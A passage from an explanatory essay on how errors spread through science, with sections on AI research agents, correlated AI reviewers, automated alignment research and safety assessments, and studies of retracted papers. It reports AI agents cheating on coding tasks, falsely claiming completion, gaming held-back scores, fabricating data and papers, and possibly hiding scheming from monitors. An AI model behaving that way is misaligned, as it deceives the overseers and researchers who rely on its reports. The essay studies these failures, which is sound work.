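The last practice is the most serious. Both systems decide which experiments to report with an internal score that takes test results into account, which resembles the flexible analysis that inflated estimates of the ego depletion effect. Suppose an agent tries 20 versions of a method on a test of 1,000 questions, and each version would get 70% right in the long run. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, so if the versions' chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average. If the agent reports only that version, the next researcher will compare new methods with an inflated figure.

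Luo and colleagues also tested whether an AI auditor could detect such problems. Its yes-or-no judgements were right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% when it also saw the system's logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures of 53.7% and 81.5% from a later version of the study. Both versions suggest that a journal that receives only the manuscript will miss most of these faults.

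Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 evaluation by Beel and others that found cruder mistakes by the original AI Scientist, which the company Sakana released in 2024. Five of the system's twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven produced manuscripts, and four of these contained wrong or invented numbers. With only seven manuscripts, the true rate of such errors could be anywhere from about 20% to 90%. The system also described established techniques as new.

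*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) is a set of research tasks in which pressure to finish conflicts with academic integrity. Liu and colleagues report that 79 of 231 runs (34.2%) ended in failure or flawed output. The tasks were designed to be difficult dilemmas, so the result doesn't show that a third of ordinary agent research is flawed.

Newer systems may be much better. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date. They ran swarms of agents on 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no major scientific error in the output they had checked by late September 2026. They had not checked all of it, and estimated that a full review would take months. Better models also don't remove the errors that older systems have already put into papers, which newer agents can still read.

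### AI reviewers that make the same mistakes

Agents can also review one another's work, and in Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment a fresh agent reviewed every result. This helps only to the extent that the reviewer and the original agent make different mistakes. The nine AI judges mentioned earlier, from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), were models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each one labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators.

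If r is the average correlation between two models' errors, a panel of k models is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. Kohli measured r = 0.391, so nine models are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected from independent judges. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, not the 99.99% that independence would predict. The whole panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8% alone.

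Labelling sentence pairs is very different from reviewing research. People also disagree about many of these pairs, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings that the models share. However, Kohli found a similar figure of 2.0 votes when models chose the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence among ten open-weight judges, which were worth 3.51 votes.

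The same study suggests that using a different model as the reviewer helps only a little. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. By the formula above, two such judges count as about 1.5 independent votes, and two different models count as about 1.6. Shared mistakes could explain why several AI reviews of the equidistribution paper missed the same gaps in its proofs.

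AI reviewers can also notice a problem and still accept the paper. Liu and colleagues cite BadScientist, a study in which agents fabricated papers without running any experiments. AI review systems accepted up to 82% of these papers, and some reviewers raised integrity concerns but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

### Checking by recalculation

AI checkers do much better when they redo the work than when they only read the paper. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 agents 111 published physics papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, a free program for calculating the properties of materials. Each agent read one paper, planned the calculations, ran them and compared the results with the published values. The agents' results were within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of the 571 numerical claims.

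Although their instructions did not call for criticism, the agents raised substantive concerns about the methods of 47 papers. Of the 88 concerns, 85 emerged only after the agents had run a calculation. One paper gave the spacing between two energy levels in a layer of tungsten disulfide as 571 meV, but the agent calculated 429 meV, and experiments had measured 400 to 410 meV. The agent's calculation for a similar material matched the paper to within 2%, so a general mistake in the agent's method was unlikely.

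Most of the 88 concerns had no experimental result to settle them, and a concern is not necessarily an error in the paper. When Huang repeated 12 of the papers on a second machine, the two sets of agents raised overlapping kinds of concern in seven. All the agents ran on the same model, so they could also share a misunderstanding of the physics. But the result of a calculation also depends on the program and its inputs, so it may correct a wrong expectation. In a longer study of a single paper on transistors, the agent expected a more accurate method to improve the device's predicted switching, but the calculation showed the opposite and the agent revised its view.

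*PRBench* (2026) reached a much gloomier conclusion. It gave agents 30 tasks from published physics papers across 11 subfields, and no agent could reliably reproduce a paper's results from start to finish. Some agents fabricated data. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Huang's agents chose which claims they could test within two to four hours, and an agent can find a mistake in part of a paper without reproducing all of it. Only 6 of the 111 papers in Huang's study received the top grade for an exact reproduction.

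An agent can recalculate a result only when the evidence is itself a calculation or the data are available. It could have rerun Geoffrey Chang's analysis from his X-ray readings, but it cannot repeat a clinical trial or a Western blot. For those, it has to rely on the published account and whatever records the researchers kept.

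## Safety assessments assembled from AI-produced alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Anthropic has begun testing whether AI agents can do some of it. A company that relied on such agents would combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, a judgement of whether its next model is safe to use. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that such an assessment could look convincing and be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

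The proposed plan works in rounds. A company uses its current model, alongside human researchers, to study the next one and estimate the probability that it is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the assessment is favorable, the company releases the next model and uses it to help assess the one after that, with people doing less of the research each time. If a scheming model is released because an assessment was wrong, that model will help write the next assessment.

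### How errors get into the assessment

Some research tasks have a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. Others have no such test, and experts can reasonably disagree about the result. People still judge some of these "fuzzy" tasks well, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus, but they make systematic errors on others. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, for which they had no good evidence.

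Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research involves many tasks of this harder kind, because nobody can directly measure whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and judge how much the results reveal about the real system. If agents learn from human feedback on such judgements, they will also learn the mistakes in that feedback.

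The paper also argues that people would find agents' errors harder to spot than one another's, partly because training rewards research that looks right to reviewers. Suppose that in every 100 papers an agent makes 50 mistakes that reviewers always notice and 10 that they always miss. Training on the reviewers' feedback removes 45 of the 50 but leaves the other 10, which the feedback never penalizes. Reviewers then find 5 mistakes instead of 50, so the research looks ten times more reliable, but it still contains the 10 they miss.

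Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Agents can produce more papers than people have time to read carefully, and they may eventually rely on arguments that people cannot follow. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, as the panel of AI judges did. If agents design the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study that uses it.

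Bowkis and colleagues' claim that agents' errors are harder to spot is mainly a forecast about more capable agents on harder tasks, and they have little direct evidence for it. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples, but the evaluators caught these cases. They also acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

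Some early evidence suggests that people miss faults in AI-run alignment research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, describes runs where four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings for automatic scoring. The researcher in charge of one run thought it had gone well, and the scores had risen steadily. The team then questioned copies of the agents taken from partway through the run. One agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another was optimising directly against the score the team had meant to hold back, and a third had submitted more than ten near-identical entries in the hope of a lucky result. The team thinks this cheating did not spoil the run, but the researcher had not noticed it.

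Such faults are hard to find partly because they are rare. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research. The median transcript had 264 commands and more than a million characters, and the median number of commands that gamed the task was one. A reviewer who read a random tenth of a transcript with one such command would miss it nine times out of ten.

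### Why trial and error may not correct them

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on later experiments and theories to correct an over-optimistic safety assessment, because the test that would expose it is the release of a misaligned model, and by then the damage could be catastrophic. They accept that science usually recovers from bad judgement, as physicists did when later work forced them to give up the ether, though less reliably in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

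The argument concerns models that are capable of severe harm and behave well until they have an opportunity to cause it. It does not apply to every fault. If a released chatbot flatters its users, for example, people will complain and the company can retrain it. Today's models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning, so researchers can still learn from mistakes they make with these models. The disagreement is about whether methods that work on them will also work on stronger models that are better at hiding what they are doing.

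### What correlation does to the combined evidence

Suppose ten papers support a safety assessment and each has a 90% chance of being sound. If the assessment needs all ten to be sound, correlation between their errors makes it more likely to be right. If the papers are separate lines of evidence and any one sound paper would be enough, correlation makes the assessment much more likely to be wrong.

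| How much of each paper's 10% chance of failure comes from one shared assumption | Chance that all ten are sound | Chance that none is sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of it | 35% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Half of it | 55% | 1 in 20 |
| All of it | 90% | 1 in 10 |

In the middle row, the shared assumption has a 95% chance of being true, and if it is true, each paper is sound with probability 0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.947. The two results are then

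0.95 × 0.947¹⁰ ≈ 0.55

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

An assessor who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the chance that none is sound by a factor of about half a billion.

Suppose the assessor would put the chance of scheming at 20% without the papers. Suppose a safe model always passes all ten studies, and a scheming model passes them all only if none of the papers is sound. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is about 1 in 40 billion if the papers are independent, but 1.2% in the middle row. Another 90 papers that relied on the same assumption would leave it at 1.2%. Research that halved the doubt about the assumption would lower it to about 0.6%.

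Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which ten papers all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. Some links between papers are easy to see, such as a shared technique, but others may be unknown. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes wrong at once.

An assessor could avoid much of the problem by using only a few key papers, but if an agent chose them, the assessor would have to trust its choice. Safety engineers have proposed mapping which pieces of evidence depend on one another, much like a dependency graph. Another proposal is to have two AI systems debate a claim so that a person has to judge only small parts of it. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing debate methods have no good way to combine the parts when their uncertainties are correlated.

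In a small example of correlated research, Arcadia Impact asked agents to collect evidence that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions, then repeated the run with a different Claude model. Without any suggestion from the team, both sets of agents chose the same unusual main evidence, the share of changes that Claude had written in a software package for testing AI models. Someone who read only the two reports might count them as separate confirmations.

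### Sparse autoencoders

Human researchers have already had trouble with a shared measure in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. As a model reads text, each layer produces long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for a concept people can recognise. Because there are often tens of thousands of patterns, a language model writes an explanation of each one. Researchers then score the explanation by how well a language model can use it to predict where in a text the pattern appears.

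In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this score by training sparse autoencoders on a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random ones. In the larger models, explanations for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models. The score fell to near chance when the team fed a trained model random noise in place of words, so it was not meaningless.

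The patterns in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, which made them easy to explain. In the trained models, the patterns became less tied to single words in later layers, but the score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders have found something the model learned, though they do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

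In an earlier study, from 2023, the score did differ between trained and random versions of a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer difference in their smaller models. A check that worked on a small model therefore failed on larger ones, and Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment methods in general could fail in this way.

In practical tests, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders on several tasks, including detecting poor-quality data (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*). In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they looked harder for a strong alternative. They had also noticed few negative results in the literature, which could be a sign of publication bias.

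By April 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried using them to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways that were absent from the detector's training data. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal values, was nearly perfect. A detector that used about 20 of the autoencoder's patterns did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones. The team speculated that the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders, but still considered them useful for some purposes, such as finding faults in datasets.

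The team based its decision on these practical tests and similar results elsewhere, not on the comparison with random networks. Both kinds of evidence support the claim that alignment researchers can rely on a poor substitute for what they want to know. But researchers exposed the problem by ordinary means within about two years of the technique becoming popular, without anyone having to release a dangerous model. They could do this because they had random networks to compare with and a task with known answers. Known answers are much harder to find when the question is whether an advanced model is scheming.

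### Testing on known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reply to Bowkis and colleagues that researchers can give agents problems whose solutions are easy to check. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth) and reward hacking. Each fault had three to five public benchmarks, and the agents' score rose only if a method improved all of them. The researchers excluded methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

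The agents found methods that worked for all ten faults. Anthropic reports that they closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The best methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they did better on almost every fault. When the agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so using several measures seems to matter.

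The agents also outscored 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Agents' results have not always carried over to larger systems. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. They recovered 97% of the possible improvement on small models, compared with 23% for two human researchers. Their best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic cautions that it tested only one idea.

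In the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 also worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, close to the 72% that the released version reached after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is weaker evidence than the results on small models, because the agent was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

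The study covers only known, measurable faults. Chen and colleagues say that some faults may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and they did not test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. Anthropic's blog published the work under the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but "well-characterized" describes the faults more fairly. Somebody still has to judge whether good scores on ten known faults mean that a new model is safe to release. The agents did not attempt that judgement, the one that most worries Bowkis and colleagues.

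Even on these measurable tasks, some agents cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of the flagged attempts re-ran the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The monitor used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it could have missed any cheating that this model does not recognise. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents' written reasoning still tends to reveal attempts to cheat, but says this may not be true of future models.

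## Whether flawed findings derail the research that cites them

The errors described so far lasted from one day to almost sixty years, and some did far more harm to later work than others.

| Case | Detection lag | How the error spread | What exposed it | Did later conclusions fall? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aβ∗56 in Alzheimer's research | 16 years | Citations, mostly background | A neuroscientist's check of the images | Few outside the two laboratories behind the claim |
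| DECREASE beta-blocker trials | At least 2 years | Meta-analyses and guidelines | University investigations | Yes. Without them, the drugs appear to raise deaths |
| Boldt's starch trials | Up to 11 years for the first 88 papers retracted | Meta-analyses and reviews | Inquiries by editors and investigators | Some pooled results shifted |
| Chang's protein structures | 5 years | One faulty program, then citations | A sharper structure from another laboratory | Some other researchers reached wrong results |
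| Brain-imaging software | 15 years for one bug | Software that thousands of studies used | Tests on people at rest | Weak results are in doubt, but nobody knows how many |
| ALVA-31 cell line | 8 years | Shared cells | Comparison with an older line | Unknown |
| SWE-bench Verified | 18 months | Every score on the benchmark | OpenAI's audit | Comparisons between models became unreliable |
| Ego depletion | 16 years | Small experiments and new theories | A reanalysis, then large replications | Yes, including two explanations of the effect |
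| Voevodsky's motivic lemma | 7 years | Proofs that used the lemma | A line-by-line check for lectures | No. A weaker lemma was enough |
| Roby's misquoted theorem | Almost 60 years | Later theory built on his construction | Formalisation in Lean | No. A sound argument existed |
| OpenAI's sign error | 1 day | Two manuscripts that used a construction | An audit or an outside expert | Yes. OpenAI withdrew both |

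How later researchers used a flawed result mattered more than how long the error went undetected. Roby's error lasted longest and had no effect, while OpenAI's was public for a day and invalidated both manuscripts that relied on it. When researchers put a flawed result into a calculation or a proof, as with the heart-drug trials and the OpenAI construction, their work usually contained the same error. When they cited it as an idea, as most laboratories did with Aβ∗56, their own conclusions mostly held up.

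These cases are famous, so they can't show how often ordinary errors do damage. Other researchers have studied citations to thousands of flawed papers, but most of them tracked something easier to measure than damage.

### Citations that continue after retraction

Scientists still cite retracted papers, and they rarely mention the retraction. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) collected the passages in which open-access biomedical articles cited retracted work. Of 13,252 passages published after the year of the retraction, only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged it. Citations to notorious papers acknowledge the retraction more often. Between 2011 and 2018, 71.7% of citations to Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism did so. But most retracted papers are obscure, and half of those in Hsiao and Schneider's collection received no more than two citations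 after the year of retraction.

Cor and Sood (2022), in *Propagation of Error*, compared 3,029 retracted papers with 5,755 others from the same journals, dates and fields. Retraction cut citations by nearly half, while citations to the other papers stayed roughly flat. Even so, about 31% of all citations to the retracted papers came a year or more after retraction. Of 256 articles with these late citations that Cor and Sood read, 234 (91%) did not mention any problem with the retracted paper. One retracted paper had reported that human stem cells can turn cancerous in the laboratory. Its authors could not repeat the result, and they withdrew the paper in 2010 as evidence increasingly pointed to contaminated cultures. It had over 375 citations by then and has received more than 400 since, mostly from articles that treat it as sound.

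An April 2026 preprint found almost no effect of retraction on citations. According to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*, four researchers followed citations to 172 clinical trial papers by Zatollah Asemi, a nutrition researcher in Iran whose work they had reported to journals in 2019. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, attached a lesser notice to 79, and left 70 unmarked. Citations to the marked and unmarked papers rose and fell in much the same way.

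Timing may explain part of the disagreement. In Cor and Sood's data the median retraction came two years after publication, when a paper is often still gathering citations. The notices on Asemi's papers came after five years on average, when citations were about to decline anyway. The comparison papers were also Asemi's, so if his reputation had put people off citing him, citations to both groups would have fallen and the preprint's comparison would not have shown the effect. The four researchers think their result applies more widely because the trials appeared in 65 journals. Jodi Schneider, who studies retractions at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, is less convinced.

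Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, examined 12 million articles and report that the share citing an already retracted paper rose from 0.18% in 2005 to 1.69% in 2024. Their own counts for 2024 (13,927 of 983,837 articles) give 1.42%, which is still a large rise. The rise seems to reflect a larger number of retracted papers to cite (14,214 in 2024 against 638 in 2005) rather than more careless scientists. In both years, each retracted paper that anyone cited received about 1.08 references after retraction on average.

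Retracted findings also reach the public through Wikipedia. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers on the English site. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning. These citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. Editors corrected them sooner when a bot had flagged the retraction, and later when the paper had many academic citations. The study counted a citation as corrected only if an editor removed it or put a warning in the article's text, not just in the reference list.

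### Why citation counts are a poor measure of damage

Citation counts don't measure how much later research relies on a false paper. Suppose one false paper has 1,000 citations, ten of them from papers whose conclusions depend on it, and another has 20 citations, 15 of them from such papers. By citation count the first looks fifty times as harmful, but the second undermines more conclusions. Counting how many citations acknowledge a retraction has the same weakness, because many of those that don't may cite the paper only as background.

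A retracted paper is not necessarily wrong. Cor and Sood read 100 retraction notices, 39 of which listed plagiarism or duplicate publication as a major reason. In *Post retraction citations in context*, Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017) describe a paper on gels for delivering eye drugs that a journal retracted in 2013 for plagiarism. All 15 of the later citations they could read were positive. Those citations credit the wrong people, but the copied findings may be sound.

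Few researchers have done the slow work of reading the citing papers to see which conclusions are at risk.

### Studies that read the citing papers

*Propagation of errors in citation networks* (van der Vet and Nijveen, 2016) traces the direct and indirect citations of a single *Nature* paper. The *Nature* paper, published in December 2012, claimed that blocking a protein called SIRT2 prevents a form of cell death. It was retracted in February 2014 after other groups failed to reproduce the result. By March 2015, 57 articles cited it directly, and the whole network, including indirect citations, contained 1,626 articles.

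Van der Vet and Nijveen read all 57 papers. Only two showed any awareness of a problem, and every review article but one presented the main finding as fact. They then searched the rest of the network for articles about this family of proteins and cell death. They found and read ten, none of which contained the retracted result. Their explanation is that anyone who writes about the finding will cite the famous original, so it reaches only papers that cite the original directly. Results from obscure journals might lose the link to their source more easily.

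Researchers kept citing a trial of omega-3 fats after the journal *Chest* retracted it in 2008 because one of its authors had falsified data. The trial claimed that the fats reduced inflammation in people with chronic lung disease. By the end of 2019, 148 publications had cited it directly, and 2,542 others had cited those publications. Of the 112 citations made after the retraction that researchers could read, 107 did not mention the retraction, and 44 of those 107 described the trial's methods or results.

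The researchers then read 152 second-generation publications, chosen because they cited recent articles that had described the trial. In 23 of them (15%), a claim seemed to come at least partly from the faked data, although none cited the trial. One review article was the source for 18 of the 23. The affected publications included a government research bulletin in Nepal and an Irish shop's advice to athletes. The 15% applies only to the publications most likely to pass the claim on, not to all 2,542.

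The two studies disagree less than they appear to. If each of van der Vet and Nijveen's ten indirect papers had a 15% chance of carrying the result, there would be a 20% chance that none did (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). They also looked only about a year after the retraction, which gave review articles little time to pass the claim on. Neither study established how many experiments depended on the retracted finding, and later work by an independent group suggests that the SIRT2 result may have been right.

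Claims can gain authority through citation even when nobody has faked anything. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Steven Greenberg (2009) mapped 242 papers on the idea that amyloid-beta damages the muscles of people with a muscle-wasting disease. Scientists tended to cite papers that supported the idea and ignore those that weakened it. Many papers that repeated the claim had no data about it, and some cited a hypothesis as if it were a fact. Greenberg found the same habits in grant applications, where researchers sometimes used the claim to justify funding. This is good evidence that distorted citation can influence what researchers believe and ask to study, but he did not measure how many of their later conclusions were wrong.

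### Where conclusions did change

The clearest damage is again in medicine. *An investigation into the impact and implications of published papers* (Avenell, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) covers twelve trials of treatments to prevent hip fractures, all from one Japanese research group. Journals published the trials between 1997 and 2011 and retracted them between 2016 and 2019. By August 2016 the trials had 1,158 citations.

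Avenell and colleagues judged how removing the trials would affect 32 reviews and guidelines that cited them. The findings of thirteen would probably change, those of eleven probably would not, and the effect on the other eight was unclear. Some of these judgements were subjective because many of the reviews did not pool data. Others rested on a recalculation, and one of those shows how a later paper can omit an earlier paper's warning.

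A 2006 review of vitamin K pooled several trials, including three of the twelve, and found that the vitamin greatly reduced hip fractures. The odds ratio, which is read much like a risk ratio, was 0.23, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.47. Because the three trials came from a single centre with unusually high-risk patients, the reviewers repeated the calculation without them. The new ratio was 0.30, with an interval from 0.05 to 1.74, which is too uncertain to show whether vitamin K helps, and the reviewers advised some caution. Japan's 2011 osteoporosis guideline cited the review as its only evidence that vitamin K prevents fractures and left out the caution.

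In an American review for a federal health agency, three of the retracted trials were the only evidence that a low dose of the bone drug risedronate prevents hip fractures. Guidance from the American College of Physicians cited four of the retracted trials as evidence for treating people at high risk of falling. Of the 68 reviews, guidelines and trials that cited the retracted work, only the vitamin K review had published a correction by 2018.

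Xu and colleagues found the same vulnerability across medicine. Evidence from other subjects is more limited. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that systematic reviews had cited about 30% of the retracted papers in its sample, but it did not determine whether the reviews' conclusions depended on them.

Thirteen altered reviews and guidelines are few compared with 1,158 citations, but guidelines affect many more people than an ordinary paper does. Avenell and colleagues also did not assess the other citing papers, which included 32 clinical trials.

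### Citations after a failed replication

Studies of retraction miss most of the findings that fail to replicate. Three studies of citations after a failed replication all found little change.

In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), Paul von Hippel followed citations to 98 of the psychology papers that the 2015 replication project had tested. A failed replication reduced citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, which was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy studied replication projects in psychology, economics and general science journals. Findings that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, and publishing the failure did not change this. Only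 12% of later citations to the failed findings acknowledged the failure.

For *Citation patterns following a strongly contradictory replication result*, Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) counted and read articles citing four psychology findings that large multi-laboratory replications had strongly contradicted. After the replications, favourable citations fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly. Most articles that cited an original study did not mention the replication. Among those that cited both and still favoured the original, about half gave a reason.

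Continuing to cite a finding after one failed replication can be reasonable, though less so in Hardwicke's four cases, where the new evidence outweighed the old. That doesn't justify leaving the replication out. None of the three studies shows how many of the citing papers depended on the finding being true. A large share may have mentioned it in an introduction and then tested something else.

### Damage to sound research nearby

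Exposing a false result can also harm research that did not depend on it. In *Retractions* (2014), Azoulay, Furman and colleagues identified about 60,000 articles on topics close to those of more than 1,100 retracted biomedical papers. After the retractions, citations to these related articles fell by 6% on average compared with similar articles elsewhere. Fewer new papers appeared in the affected fields, and NIH funding fell even more sharply. Retractions for plagiarism or a publisher's mistake had no such effect.

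Citations to related articles fell by 6%, about a tenth of the percentage fall for the retracted papers themselves. But each retracted paper had about 54 related articles, so if all of these papers were equally well cited to begin with, the related articles together lost about five times as many citations as the retracted paper.

Some scientists who leave a field after a retraction may be responding sensibly, because a false result can mean that the surrounding research holds less promise than people thought. Azoulay and colleagues think fear for reputation also plays a part. Among retractions that left nothing for others to build on, fraud harmed neighbouring articles much more than honest error did. Scientists in industry, who probably worry less about academic standing, reacted much less than academics. If reputation is part of the explanation, some sound research lost readers and funding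 for no good reason.

The stem-cell fraud of the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang seems to have both misled later research and delayed it. In 2005 he claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and laboratories around the world tried to build on the work. The stem-cell researcher Robert Lanza said it "sent a lot of scientists on a wild goose chase". After the fraud was exposed, the South Korean government cut back its investment in stem-cell research for five years. Some researchers left the field, and several years passed before others explored one of the methods in Hwang's paper. In 2007 Harvard researchers showed that some of his lesser claims were useful.

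In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) found that citations to each of an author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year after a retraction. There was no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves. Matt Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes a later study by the same team in which the most eminent co-authors on a retracted paper lost almost no citations, while their less eminent colleagues lost significantly more.

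### The costs that citations do not record

Nearly all of this research starts from published papers, so it may underestimate the harm that flawed findings do. A doctoral student who spends three years trying to extend a false result, and leaves with nothing to publish, never cites it. Neither does a laboratory that tries for a year and moves on, as one in Maryland did with Aβ∗56, or a scientist whose grant application fails because it contradicts an accepted error, as happened with Chang's structures. If twenty laboratories each lose a year of one person's work, twenty years of work are lost without producing a citation. A false result that makes every follow-up experiment fail will therefore have few dependent papers, and a citation study will show little damage.

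The opposing argument is that researchers are supposed to find out what works by trying it, and many projects based on true findings also fail, so only the extra failures caused by a false finding count as damage. Most of the visible evidence also suggests that the damage is limited. Few outside laboratories depended on Aβ∗56, and most of the false mathematical lemmas that many people used could be repaired. Retraction reduces citations in the larger comparison, and half of retracted papers receive almost none afterwards.

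Most flawed findings probably don't derail later papers that only mention them. Clinical trials are an exception because a few faked studies changed reviews and the guidelines based on them. Neither side of the debate has figures for how much effort false findings waste, so the claim that science loses little to them is as unsupported as the claim that it loses a great deal.

A decisive study would replicate a random sample of findings from one field, rather than starting from retractions. Reviewers who did not know the replication results would then read the papers citing each finding and judge whether their conclusions would hold without it. If a paper had pooled data, the reviewers would redo the calculation without the finding. They would then repeat the process only for papers that cite the dependent ones. Van der Vet and Nijveen ended with much the same question, whether the conclusions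 of any original studies would have to be dropped because they relied on a retracted result.

The study would need a large sample. If only 2% of citations are dependent, a reader of 57 citing papers has about a 32% chance of finding no dependent ones, and estimating the rate to within one percentage point would take about 750 papers. The study would also have to ask laboratories about attempts they never published, how many months they took and whether any students gave up their degrees. It would need the same information about findings that replicated, to show how much failure is normal. People forget failed projects or would rather not discuss them, so the interviews would have to start soon after a finding appeared, before anyone knew whether it was true.

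## Mathematical models of how errors spread and die out

Researchers can use a mathematical model to calculate exactly what would happen if scientists checked one another's work more often, but only for an imaginary science that follows simple rules. Citation studies cannot show this for real science, because nobody can rerun its history with more checking.

### The cumulative knowledge process

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues call their model the cumulative knowledge process. Researchers add results one at a time, and each new result builds on exactly one earlier result, so the dependency graph is a tree that grows from a single starting point. Every addition follows four rules:

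1. The researchers choose at random which earlier result to build on. The chance of choosing a result is proportional to its weight, which is 1 plus the number of believed results that already build directly on it. Popular results therefore attract more work.
2. With probability ε, the new result contains a primary error, which nobody notices at this point.
3. With probability p, the checking probability, the researchers also check what the new result rests on. They start with the new result and work back along its chain for up to k steps, the checking depth. They stop at the first result that contains a primary error or that somebody has already marked as false.
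4. If they find such a result, they mark it as false, along with everything between it and the new result. Nobody builds on a marked result again.

A result counts as false if it or any result it builds on contains a primary error. To follow a single error, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also study a simpler version in which only the starting result contains a primary error and every later result inherits it. The error dies out if researchers eventually mark every result in the tree.

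### A small tree worked by hand

Suppose A is the false starting result and checks go three steps back.

| Step | New result | Builds on | Chance of that choice | Check | Results still believed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | B | A | Certain | No | A, B |
| 2 | C | B | 1/3 | No | A, B, C |
| 3 | D | B | 2/5 | No | A, B, C, D |
| 4 | E | C | 1/7 | Yes, and it finds A | D |
| 5 | F | D | Certain | No | D, F |
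| 6 | G | F | 1/3 | Yes, and it finds B, already marked | None |

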